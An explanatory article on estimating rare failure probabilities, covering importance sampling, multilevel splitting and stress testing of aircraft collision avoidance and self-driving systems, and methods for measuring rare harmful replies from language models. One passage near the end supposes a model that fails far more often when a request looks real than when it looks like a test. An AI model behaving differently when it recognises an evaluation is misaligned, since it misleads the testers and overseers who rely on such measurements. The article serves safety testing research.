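The number of draws needed depends on how much the scores vary. Completing the square in the integral shows that the average squared score is e^25 times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10. This average is 5.49 × 10^−13, or 6.68 times the square of the failure probability. Subtracting 1 from 6.68 gives a relative variance of 5.68 per draw, and dividing that by 0.1² gives about 570 draws, roughly 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

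The ideal proposal distribution would produce only failing scenarios, in their real proportions. Every draw would then have a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single draw would give it exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, but it is a useful target to approximate.

### Learning the proposal in rounds

In a realistic simulator, the tester doesn't know where the failures are. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable centre, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

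The first round will probably contain no failures, so the method scores how close each run came to failing and temporarily counts the worst runs as failures. According to Corso and colleagues, testers often use the worst 1% to 20%. The method weights these runs by p(x)/q(x), fits a new proposal to them and repeats the process. Without the weights, it would fit the scenarios that its last proposal favoured instead of those that are really most likely.

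The table follows the method on the example above, counting the worst 10% as failures and assuming enough draws for chance errors to be negligible:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Level that counts as failure | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

By the fourth round, 42% of the draws exceed 5, so the method can use the real failure level. Finding the proposal takes 4,000 draws, at 1,000 a round, and the final estimate takes several hundred more.

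### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, doesn't need a formula for the proposal. It sets a series of levels on the progress score and multiplies the chances of getting from each to the next:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

The tester runs N random scenarios, keeps those that reach the first level and copies them until there are N again. The tester then alters each copy's disturbances slightly in a short random walk, rejecting any change that would take the scenario back below the level. The share of the new scenarios that reach the next level estimates the next factor in the product.

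Six stages, each with a probability of 0.1, give a failure probability of 10^−6. If all the samples were independent, N samples per stage would give each stage's estimate a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 9/N. For small errors, these variances add up to 54/N. A relative standard error of 10% means 54/N = 0.1², which requires 5,400 samples per stage, or about 32,000 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

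Stages with unequal probabilities are much less efficient. One stage with a probability of 0.001 and three with 0.1 also reach 10^−6, but they need about 103,000 samples a stage. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) notes that, for a given number of levels, the variance is lowest when every stage has the same probability. Testers don't have to know the right levels beforehand, because they can keep the worst 10% of runs at each stage and use the cutoff as the level. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) found that, with many samples, this is as accurate as using the best fixed levels.

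The figure of 5,400 samples per stage assumes that the copies become independent, but a short random walk leaves them similar to their parents. If three copies provide only as much information as one independent sample, each stage needs 16,200. Errors can also carry over between stages, because later samples descend from earlier ones. If the errors at all six stages rose and fell together, the relative errors would add up instead of the variances, and each stage would need 32,400 samples. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is correct on average, but the proof assumes exact resampling, which a random walk only approximates.

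A bad progress score can do more damage. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) shows that the variance has an extra term when the chance of reaching the next level depends on where a sample starts. Suppose a reactor's progress score is its temperature, but only contaminated batches explode, and 1 batch in 1,000 is contaminated. If contamination doesn't affect the temperature early on, the 540 runs that survive the first stage include an average of about 0.5 contaminated batches. In 58% of attempts they include none, and those attempts will estimate the probability of an explosion as zero unless the random walk can introduce contamination later.

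### Rewarding likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances one step at a time. Lee and colleagues give the adversary a total reward of

sum of log p(x | s) over the steps + (R if the run ends in failure, or −d if it does not)

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in the current state s, R is a fixed bonus that is zero or more, and d is the distance by which the system avoided failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the first term favours likely sequences. The distance guides the search before it has found any failures. For example, if R = 0 and two aircraft pass 600 feet apart after ordinary manoeuvres with a total log probability of −10, the run scores −610. A run that ends in a near-collision, which counts as a failure, after less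 likely manoeuvres with a total log probability of −40 scores higher, at −40. Failures are ranked only by their likelihood, so a severe failure scores no higher than an equally likely mild one.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. It could return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds. It searched with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and spends more time on the promising branches. A failure was a near-collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

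The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. These aren't estimates of the risk, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then made the encounters more dangerous. Plain sampling found no near-collisions in the two-aircraft setup with the same computing time.

In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that pilots take to respond, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In several three-aircraft encounters, the systems coordinated in pairs and sent each aircraft conflicting messages. All three aircraft then received the same instruction and converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

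Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 such paths from 10 starting positions. The reverse search, for near-collisions with TCAS but not with ACAS X, found 39 paths from 22 starting positions. Separate simulations, including one set of 75 million encounters, had shown that ACAS X was safer overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions. Comparing averages would have missed the cases in which ACAS X was worse.

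For cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures more efficiently. Searching for a single best path still leaves other failures unexplored. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely. It aims instead to capture the whole distribution of failures.

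### Testing a self-driving system

Importance sampling gets harder when a scenario has many steps, because the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios from each step. If a proposal doubles or halves the probability of what happens at each of 50 steps, two runs can differ in weight by a factor of 4^50, or about 10^30. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

The ideal proposal takes account of the current state. Corso and colleagues give the rule

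q(x | s) = p(x | s) × P(failure from the next state) / P(failure from s)

Suppose a gust has a 10% chance of hitting a drone, which then has a 10% chance of crashing. Without the gust, the chance of a crash is 0.1%. The total chance of a crash is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109, so the ideal proposal includes the gust in 0.01/0.0109 = 92% of simulations. In practice, the tester has to estimate these failure probabilities. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents an adaptive method for long simulations of this kind.

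In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the behaviour of only one other vehicle at a time. For each vehicle near the car under test, their simulator multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more common. The other vehicles behave naturally, so they add nothing to the variation in the weights.

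*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) used this method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test route, it estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The paper reports that the method speeds up testing by "orders of magnitude" but gives no exact multiple. The speed-up matters far more for safe cars. At Autoware's estimated crash rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, while a car as safe as an average human driver would need about 33 million miles.

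The test also found a bug that a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed. If another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the car planned a new path and got stuck. The developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. However, the simulations gave the driving software the true positions of other road users, so they did not test whether it could detect them.

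The proposal also estimates which manoeuvres would cause a crash by using human driving behaviour as a stand-in for the car's. A manoeuvre that people handle easily but the car handles badly may therefore be simulated too rarely. Liu and colleagues mix in some natural behaviour to reduce the effect of such errors.

Other researchers reuse the results of a failure search to build the proposal. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino train an adversary to cause failures, turn its behaviour into a proposal and correct the results with weights. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar sequence, in which testers find the likely failure region, concentrate their tests there and certify a failure probability. Both approaches depend on how much of the failure region the initial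 search finds.

### When the proposal misses a region

Suppose the system that fails above 5 also fails below −4, and the tester doesn't know it. The true failure probability is then about 3.2 × 10^−5, nearly all of it from the second region. A draw from the proposal centred on 5 has about a 1 in 10^19 chance of landing below −4. The usual 570 draws will therefore give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10^−7, which is about 110 times too low, with an apparent relative error of 10%. Repeating the test will give nearly the same answer, and more draws will only make the tester more confident in it.

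The method is still correct on average because a draw below −4 would get a weight typically above 100 trillion, but such a draw is too rare to expect in practice. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. The true relative error grows exponentially as the failure becomes rarer, while the error calculated from the draws can look reasonable.

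A tester who knew about both regions could easily fix this by taking half the draws from a distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −4, which gives a relative error of 10% with about 980 draws. Arief and colleagues recommend this kind of mixture, with one distribution centred on each "dominating point", which is roughly the most likely failure in its part of the failure region.

The methods that learn a proposal can fail in the same way. In the cross-entropy method, a proposal restricted to a single normal distribution can't cover two distant regions well. In multilevel splitting, all the surviving copies may descend from runs that were heading for the same region. Testers sometimes start from the failures of an earlier, less safe version of a system, which are easier to find, but this won't reveal a new kind of failure in the final version.

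Missing a region matters little if the region holds little probability. If the second region started at −6 instead of −4, it would add only 0.3% to the total, although the theoretical variance would still be enormous. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that the usual variance-based criterion is too strict in such cases. However, the tester can't know how much probability a missed region holds without finding it.

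A modest number of plain runs can catch the worst errors. If the failure probability were 2.9 × 10^−7, 100,000 plain runs would contain 0.03 failures on average. If values below −4 also cause failures, the chance of seeing at least one rises to 96%. A single failure would therefore be strong evidence that the proposal had missed something. This check can't detect a missed region that merely doubles a tiny risk, but it needs far fewer runs than measuring the whole risk by plain sampling.

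Arief and colleagues offer a stronger protection for some systems. They train a classifier to separate safe scenarios from dangerous ones, then adjust it until it counts as safe only those scenarios that the test results prove safe. The proof relies on danger changing in only one direction as each input increases. For example, if a car can stop safely with a 10-metre gap and a closing speed of 5 m/s, it can also stop with a larger gap and a lower speed. Importance sampling over the remaining scenarios then estimates an upper limit on the failure probability. A poor classifier makes this limit too high, which is safer than making it too low. But a system that fails at both ends of an input's range, like the one above, doesn't meet the condition that danger changes in only one direction.

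### From scenarios to hypotheses

The same samplers can also draw hypotheses. The posterior then replaces p(x), and the harm probability h replaces the yes-or-no result of a run. The natural target for finding dangerous hypotheses is the posterior times h.

The best target for estimating the average harm probability depends on how the assessor measures h. If the assessor can calculate h exactly for each hypothesis drawn, the posterior times h is the ideal proposal. But often the assessor can only run one simulation and see whether the reactor explodes. Corso and colleagues cite a proof that the best proposal is then proportional to the posterior times the *square root* of h. For the four hypotheses about the reactor, the table shows how often each proposal draws each one, and how many simulations it needs for a relative error of 10%:

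| | Posterior | Posterior × h | Posterior × √h |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stable" | 90% | 11% | 59% |
| "Weak cooling" | 9% | 22% | 26% |
| "Impurity" | 0.9% | 55% | 13% |
| "Breakdown" | 0.1% | 12% | 2% |
| Simulations needed | 12,100 | 12,100 | 3,400 |

Targeting the posterior times h is no better here for estimating the risk than drawing from the posterior. It produces many more explosions, but an occasional explosion under "stable" gets 500 times the weight of one under "impurity", which makes the estimate erratic. An assessor may therefore want to use separate proposals for finding failures and estimating their risk.

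Multilevel splitting can use h as its progress score. In the reactor example, 10% of the posterior belongs to hypotheses with h of at least 0.02, 1% to those with at least 0.5, and 0.1% to those with at least 0.99. These levels make three stages with a probability of 0.1 each. The random walk is the difficult part because it has to change one hypothesis into another. Small changes to the coolant flow will never turn "weak cooling" into "impurity", so when the list of hypotheses is long, the search also needs a way to move to completely different explanations.

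## Estimating rare failures of language models

The methods of the last section also work on language models, where a scenario is one reply the model might write. The model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A prompt that has produced a thousand harmless replies can therefore produce a harmful one on the next try.

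### Why one in a million matters

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one reply in a million were harmful, ChatGPT would give about 2,500 harmful replies a day, and a rate of one in a billion would still produce two or three.

Ordinary safety tests are too small to measure the rates of rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a published test in which none of the 2,800 runs showed the targeted misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved once in 1,000 runs on average would still have a 6% chance of producing that result.

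A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the model seldom samples the failing reply, whatever the prompt. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in a million, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. Over a million different prompts, each fails once on average. But anyone who finds a prompt that A fails on can use it to make A fail every time, while someone who sends B the same prompt 10,000 times has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A tester therefore has to search over prompts to find A's failures and over replies to find B's.

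### Rare inputs, and how to score tiny estimates

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events that are rare because few inputs cause them. They used a benchmark that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published in 2025, with small models of one, two and four layers. Each input is a sequence of random tokens, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the event is that it picks a particular target token. Wu and Hilton had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu tested 256 targets with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

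Wu and Hilton first needed a fair way to score the estimates. Squared error is unsuitable because the less rare events dominate it. An estimate ten times too high for a probability of 10^−9 has a squared error of about 8 × 10^−17, while an estimate only 10% too high for a probability of 10^−5 has a squared error of 10^−12, over 12,000 times as much. Scores based on ratios or logarithms avoid this, but they become infinite when the estimate is zero, which happens often with rare events. Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in real use would not know.

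Parulekar and Liu's score for an estimate p of a true probability q is

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The factor in front gives a tenfold error about the same loss at 10^−5 as at 10^−9. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the probability they actually believe.

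The number α sets how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it. At α = 1.5, with ε close to zero, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. The number ε sets the penalty for an estimate of zero, so it affects the scores of methods that often return zero.

Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network from which it computes the next token. The progress score is how far the target token is behind the leading token. The method fits a distribution to the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, then keeps the best 40% or so of its samples at each stage. At that rate, reaching a probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 stages.

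The main rival also uses activations. It splits each one into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones. Its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest events. Two further methods search the inputs directly, and they often found no input that triggered the target and returned zero. The table gives the average losses of the two activation methods:

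| Penalty | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5) | Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | Recombining | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Harsher on low estimates (α = 2) | Splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Harsher on low estimates (α = 2) | Recombining | 8 | 2,020 | 860 |

Splitting scores better when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but recombining scores better when underestimates are penalized more, because its errors are mostly overestimates. An assessor looking for severe harm would usually want to penalize underestimates more. Splitting's advantage under equal weighting is also less reliable than it looks, because at a probability of 10^−9, even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, so the reference itself has an error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer scored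 better for every model.

Neither method is precise. Splitting's errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across targets, depending on the model and the kind of input, so errors of a factor of five or more were common. Much of the error comes from the fitted distribution. When the researchers fitted a normal distribution, 11 of 12 estimates on the hardest kind of input were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 1 of 12 for the heavier-tailed distribution they chose. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as recombining.

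### Sampling from an altered copy

Yang and colleagues study events that are rare among a model's own replies. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. They then use the copy as the proposal distribution for importance sampling.

They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In most cases, the event was a particular target token appearing in a reply of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. This is not harmful in itself, but its probability can be calculated accurately enough to check other estimates. At every step of an ordinary reply, the model assigns a probability to the target coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the target first appears, then averaging the sums over many replies, gives an estimate of the event's probability. For example, if the target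 has a 10^−9 chance at each of ten steps, a single reply gives an estimate of 10^−8 without ever containing the target. For the rarest events, these reference values had errors of only about 1%.

The researchers counted how many replies each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. For events with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in 50-token replies from GPT-2, plain sampling needed about 92 million replies and sampling from the altered copy needed about 1,100. Training the copy takes another 38,400 replies and much extra computation, so the overall reduction in computation was about 950-fold. With 128 replies after training, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10^−7 were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value.

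Training a copy wastes computation when the event is fairly common. When the event was three given words appearing in order, with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. The two used roughly the same amount at a probability of 3 in 100,000, and at about one in a million the method used 35 times less. When the words could come in any order, the largest saving was only 11-fold, because the trained copy had to cover every order.

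These tests had the advantage of an unusually good training signal, the probability of the target token itself. For an event such as "the agent deleted important data", researchers would need a substitute. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. If the signal doesn't cover some of the ways the failure can happen, the copy may rarely produce them. The estimate will then usually be too low, as with any proposal that misses a failure region.

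### Moving effort to promising partial replies

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues leaves the model unchanged and samples more heavily from replies that look suspicious while they are still incomplete. Suppose a tester starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look harmless and two look as if they might turn toxic. The tester then generates 50 continuations from each group. Each group keeps its total weight, so the harmless continuations get 0.98/50 = 0.0196 each and the suspicious ones get 0.02/50 = 0.0004 each. The tester regroups the replies several times, and the final estimate is the total weight of the replies that end up toxic. This estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but it varies more between runs when the groups are poorly chosen.

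The first test used a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, and a classifier that scores toxicity. For one opening, plain sampling of about a million stories produced only 13 toxic ones, which gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^−5. Each run of the method used 14,336 stories. Grouping by the classifier's score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, since the first few words of a story give the classifier little information. Grouping by the model's internal activations early in the story and by the score later was up to 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling.

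The lowest relative error the paper reports, 1%, is for an average over 40 runs. Individual runs of the same version had a standard deviation of 2.07 × 10^−5, larger than the probability being estimated. Even an average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 26%, so the 1% is mostly luck. The two rival methods, which sample from altered distributions, varied more than plain sampling would have with the same number of stories.

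The second test used prompts that ask for harmful help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reported reference probabilities for three kinds of harm were between 0.25% and 3.8%. The better version's estimates, averaged over five runs, differed from these by 14% to 26%. These failures are common enough to count directly, and for the two more common kinds, counting them in 1,024 plain replies would have given estimates at least as steady.

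The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues set up each method for one level of toxicity, then lowered the level and reused the same stories. At the lowest level, the other two methods' estimates were about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the original event and rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. The weighted ensemble's errors were between 1% and 14%.

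### Making a failure common, then extrapolating back

Developers often fine-tune a model to suppress a failure, so they have one version from before the change and one from after it. Reichherzer and colleagues instead start from these two versions. Their method, ALE, reverses the change and exaggerates the reversal until the failure is common, measures how often it occurs, and extrapolates back to estimate its rate in the fine-tuned model.

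A strength of −1 is the fine-tuned model, 0 is the earlier model, and positive strengths reverse the fine-tuning past that point. In the opening example, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison instead. At strength 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies failed.

To extrapolate, the method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a straight line. It gets the slope from the failures themselves. The token probabilities show how fast each failing reply becomes more probable as the strength rises, and the average of these growth rates over the failures is the slope of the log failure rate. If P is the measured rate at strength a, and s is the slope, the estimated rate at strength b is

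P × exp((b − a) × s)

Suppose 12% of replies fail at strength 4.5 and the slope is 1.5. The estimate for the fine-tuned model is then 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000.

The line can bend if there are several ways to fail. Suppose the 12% combines one failure with a probability of 8% and a growth rate of 1, and another with a probability of 4% and a growth rate of 2.5. Their average growth rate, weighted by probability, is still 1.5. But if each kept its own rate as we followed the line back, the second would fall almost to zero and the first would fall more slowly than the line. The true failure rate would be about 3 in 10,000, ten times the estimate.

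ALE chooses the strength at which to measure by running an automatic scan that needs no failure labels. In 37 of 41 tests, its estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Each estimate used 1,024 labelled replies. In the 14 cases with short pieces of code, ALE used about 3,600 replies on average, including the scan, while measuring the opening example directly takes a few hundred thousand.

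For longer pieces of code, the worst estimates were about five times too high and eight times too low. Importance sampling from the same replies was more accurate when the exaggerated model produced the same failing programs as the fine-tuned one. When the exaggerated model produced none of those programs, importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another. A tester can't tell whether the models share failing programs without the direct counts that the estimates are meant to replace, but a large gap between the two estimates is a sign that at least one is wrong.

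### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Estimates for a fixed prompt do not show how the risk varies between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), presents a method that accounts for this variation. According to Liu and colleagues, the method estimates the probability of the failure separately for many prompts, fits a curve to the highest values and extends the curve to the larger number of prompts expected in use.

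Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10^−7, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−6. If the highest risk keeps growing in proportion to the number of prompts, the riskiest of a million will have a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Researchers can make this forecast without seeing any failures at that level, though measuring a probability of 10^−7 for each prompt may require one of the methods above.

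The forecast assumes that the tail has the same shape beyond the tested prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 is in a language neglected in safety training, and the model has a 50% chance of failing on each of those prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, and the other prompts would not reveal the problem. The riskiest of a million prompts would have a failure probability of 50%, about 500 times the forecast.

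### A limit that is never too high

An estimate of the probability of harm can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound, which the true probability can't be below. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, the model writes it 0.1% of the time. Suppose another harmful reply has a probability of 0.03%. Since the model can't write both replies at once, their probabilities add, and the chance of harm is at least 0.13%, whatever the other replies contain.

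The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token and is too large to explore completely. Nazeri and colleagues first explore branches that are fairly probable and whose activations resemble those of known harmful replies. When the opening of a reply is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the search adds the probability of the whole branch to its total and moves on. This total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is lower, but it is still valid.

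The researchers tested prompts asking for dangerous or illegal help on two open models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens. For most of the prompts, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. Plain sampling found no harmful replies, but the search found some in nearly every setting. Its highest lower limits on the probability of a harmful reply were about 3 × 10^−14 for Phi-4 and 1.3 × 10^−6 for Llama. If a million people sent Llama the prompt with the highest limit, using the same settings, they would get at least one harmful reply on average.

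Plain sampling gave upper limits between 3.8% and 28.4%. These were high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 11 to 95 ordinary replies. For Phi-4, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about 10^−14 to more than a quarter.

In the terms used for the steel plate, a lower limit can de-certify a model but never certify it. Even if the limit is far below the acceptable risk, the unexplored branches could still contain any amount of harm. In two settings, the search on Phi-4 found nothing and gave a limit of zero, which is a valid lower limit for any model. The limit also depends on how harm is defined. For example, a list of banned words may count a harmless reply that mentions one of them.

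### How the methods compare

The last column of the table gives the rarest event for which the researchers had a reference probability.

| Method | Access needed | Likely error | Rarest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | Far too low if the fitted distribution lacks heavy tails | About 10^−9 |
| Altered copy (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, and a signal to guide training | Correct on average in theory, usually too low if the copy misses some ways of failing | About 10^−9 |
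| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Partial replies and a harm score, ideally activations too | Correct on average, but single runs vary widely | About 10^−5 |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | All token probabilities from two versions of the model | Either direction if the line bends | A few in 100,000 |
| Lower limit (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and activations | Never too high, often far too low | No reference |

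Most of these methods need access that companies rarely give to outsiders. A tester who can only continue partial replies and read the text could use the weighted ensemble with a harm score, but that version did worse than plain sampling on the toxic stories.

The events tested at probabilities near 10^−9 are the simplest ones, such as the appearance of a particular token, whose probability researchers can compute or estimate by counting in small models. For harmful advice or insecure code, someone has to judge whole replies, and the tests with reliable reference values stop near 10^−5. Nobody has yet shown that a method that is accurate for rare tokens can estimate equally well how often an agent does something disastrous after hours of work. The longest replies in Yang and colleagues' tests had 50 tokens.

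### Changing use and models that recognise a test

The failure rate that the public experiences also depends on what people ask:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of prompts of each kind) × (failure rate on that kind)

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail 1% of the time, and failures on other prompts are negligible. The overall failure rate is one in a million. If the trick spreads online and its share of prompts rises to 1 in 100, the rate becomes 1 in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Parulekar and Liu give such attacks as a reason failures that are negligible in training can become common in use, but the inputs in their experiments are random tokens. The other experiments mostly fix the prompt, so someone still has to estimate how common each kind of prompt is and revise those estimates as users' habits change.

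A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails once in a billion replies when a prompt looks like a test, but once in 1,000 when the same request looks real. Importance sampling on the test prompt would correctly give a rate of one in a billion, because its weights adjust for drawing replies from an altered model, not for differences between test prompts and real ones. Testers can reduce the problem by using prompts from real conversations, with their context intact, and comparing the results with those from their usual tests.

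## Learning to propose plausible hypotheses that predict harm

It is hard for a random walk to get from "weak cooling" to "impurity", but a generator that writes every hypothesis from scratch doesn't have to make that move. Researchers can train a neural network as this generator by rewarding it for hypotheses that both fit the data and predict harm.

### Assuming that the harm happens

In amortised inference, designers train the network in advance on many datasets and proposed actions, so that it can respond quickly to a new one. To direct it towards danger, they add an assumption to the data: someone took the action, and the harm followed. If the proposal to heat the reactor is not itself evidence about the mixture, Bayes' rule gives

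P(H | D, a, harm) = P(H | D) × P(harm | H, a) / P(harm | D, a)

The numerator is p × h for that hypothesis, and the denominator is the average harm probability, so "impurity" gets 55% of the draws instead of 0.9%. The chance of missing "impurity" in twenty draws is 83% with the ordinary posterior and about 1 in 8 million with the new distribution.

The designers can check each suggestion by calculating its prior, likelihood and h, so the serious risk is still that the search misses a mode. Calculating posteriors also requires dividing by the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses. A sum over only the hypotheses found is too small, which makes every posterior too high and so errs towards caution.

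### Building a hypothesis piece by piece

Most generators learn to imitate examples, but nobody has a collection of correct hypotheses to imitate. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026), a survey, contrasts these generators with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which need only a way to score a finished object. A GFlowNet starts with an empty hypothesis and adds one part at a time until it stops. The finished hypothesis x receives a positive score R(x), called the reward. To search for harm, the designers can set R(x) to prior × likelihood × h.

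The aim is to produce each hypothesis x with a probability proportional to R(x). This is harder than it sounds, because the generator can often reach the same hypothesis by adding its parts in different orders. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, gave a condition that handles this. For every route from the empty hypothesis to a finished one,

Z × P_F(route) = R(x) × P_B(route)

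P_F(route) is the probability that the generator takes that route, found by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. P_B(route) is the probability that a second procedure, which removes parts from the finished hypothesis, retraces the route backwards. Z is a single number that the network learns.

To see why this works, add up both sides over all the routes that lead to x. The left side becomes Z × P(x). On the right, the probabilities of the backward routes add up to 1, because the second procedure must get back to the start somehow. So

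P(x) = R(x) / Z

and since the probabilities of all hypotheses add up to 1, Z must be the total reward.

Suppose a hypothesis can include a sticking valve, a failed alarm, both or neither, with these invented rewards:

| Hypothesis | Reward | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | 10% |
| Valve sticks | 2 | 20% |
| Alarm fails | 3 | 30% |
| Both | 4 | 40% |

At its first step, one generator that meets the condition stops 10% of the time, adds the valve 40% of the time and adds the alarm 50% of the time. After adding the valve first, it adds the alarm half the time, and after adding the alarm first, it adds the valve 40% of the time. It therefore produces "both" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. On the route that adds the valve first, the left side of the condition is 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. If the backward procedure is equally likely to remove either part first, the right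 side is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

A generator trained to maximise the reward would produce "both" every time. One that sampled *routes* in proportion to reward would still produce "both" too often, in 8/14 (57%) of samples, because two routes lead to it. The error grows quickly with the number of parts, since a hypothesis with ten parts can have 3.6 million routes.

Training reduces the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

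loss = [log(Z × P_F(route) / (R(x) × P_B(route)))]²

Whitammer and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero on every route, the generator samples exactly in proportion to the reward. Earlier training methods compared one step at a time, so information from the final reward had to pass back through the route step by step. Comparing the whole route at once made training faster in their experiments.

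Sampling in proportion to reward also handles near-copies better than searching for the maximum. If 100 separate contaminants replace "impurity", each gets 0.55% of the samples, but together they still get 55%. A search for the largest p × h would now return "weak cooling".

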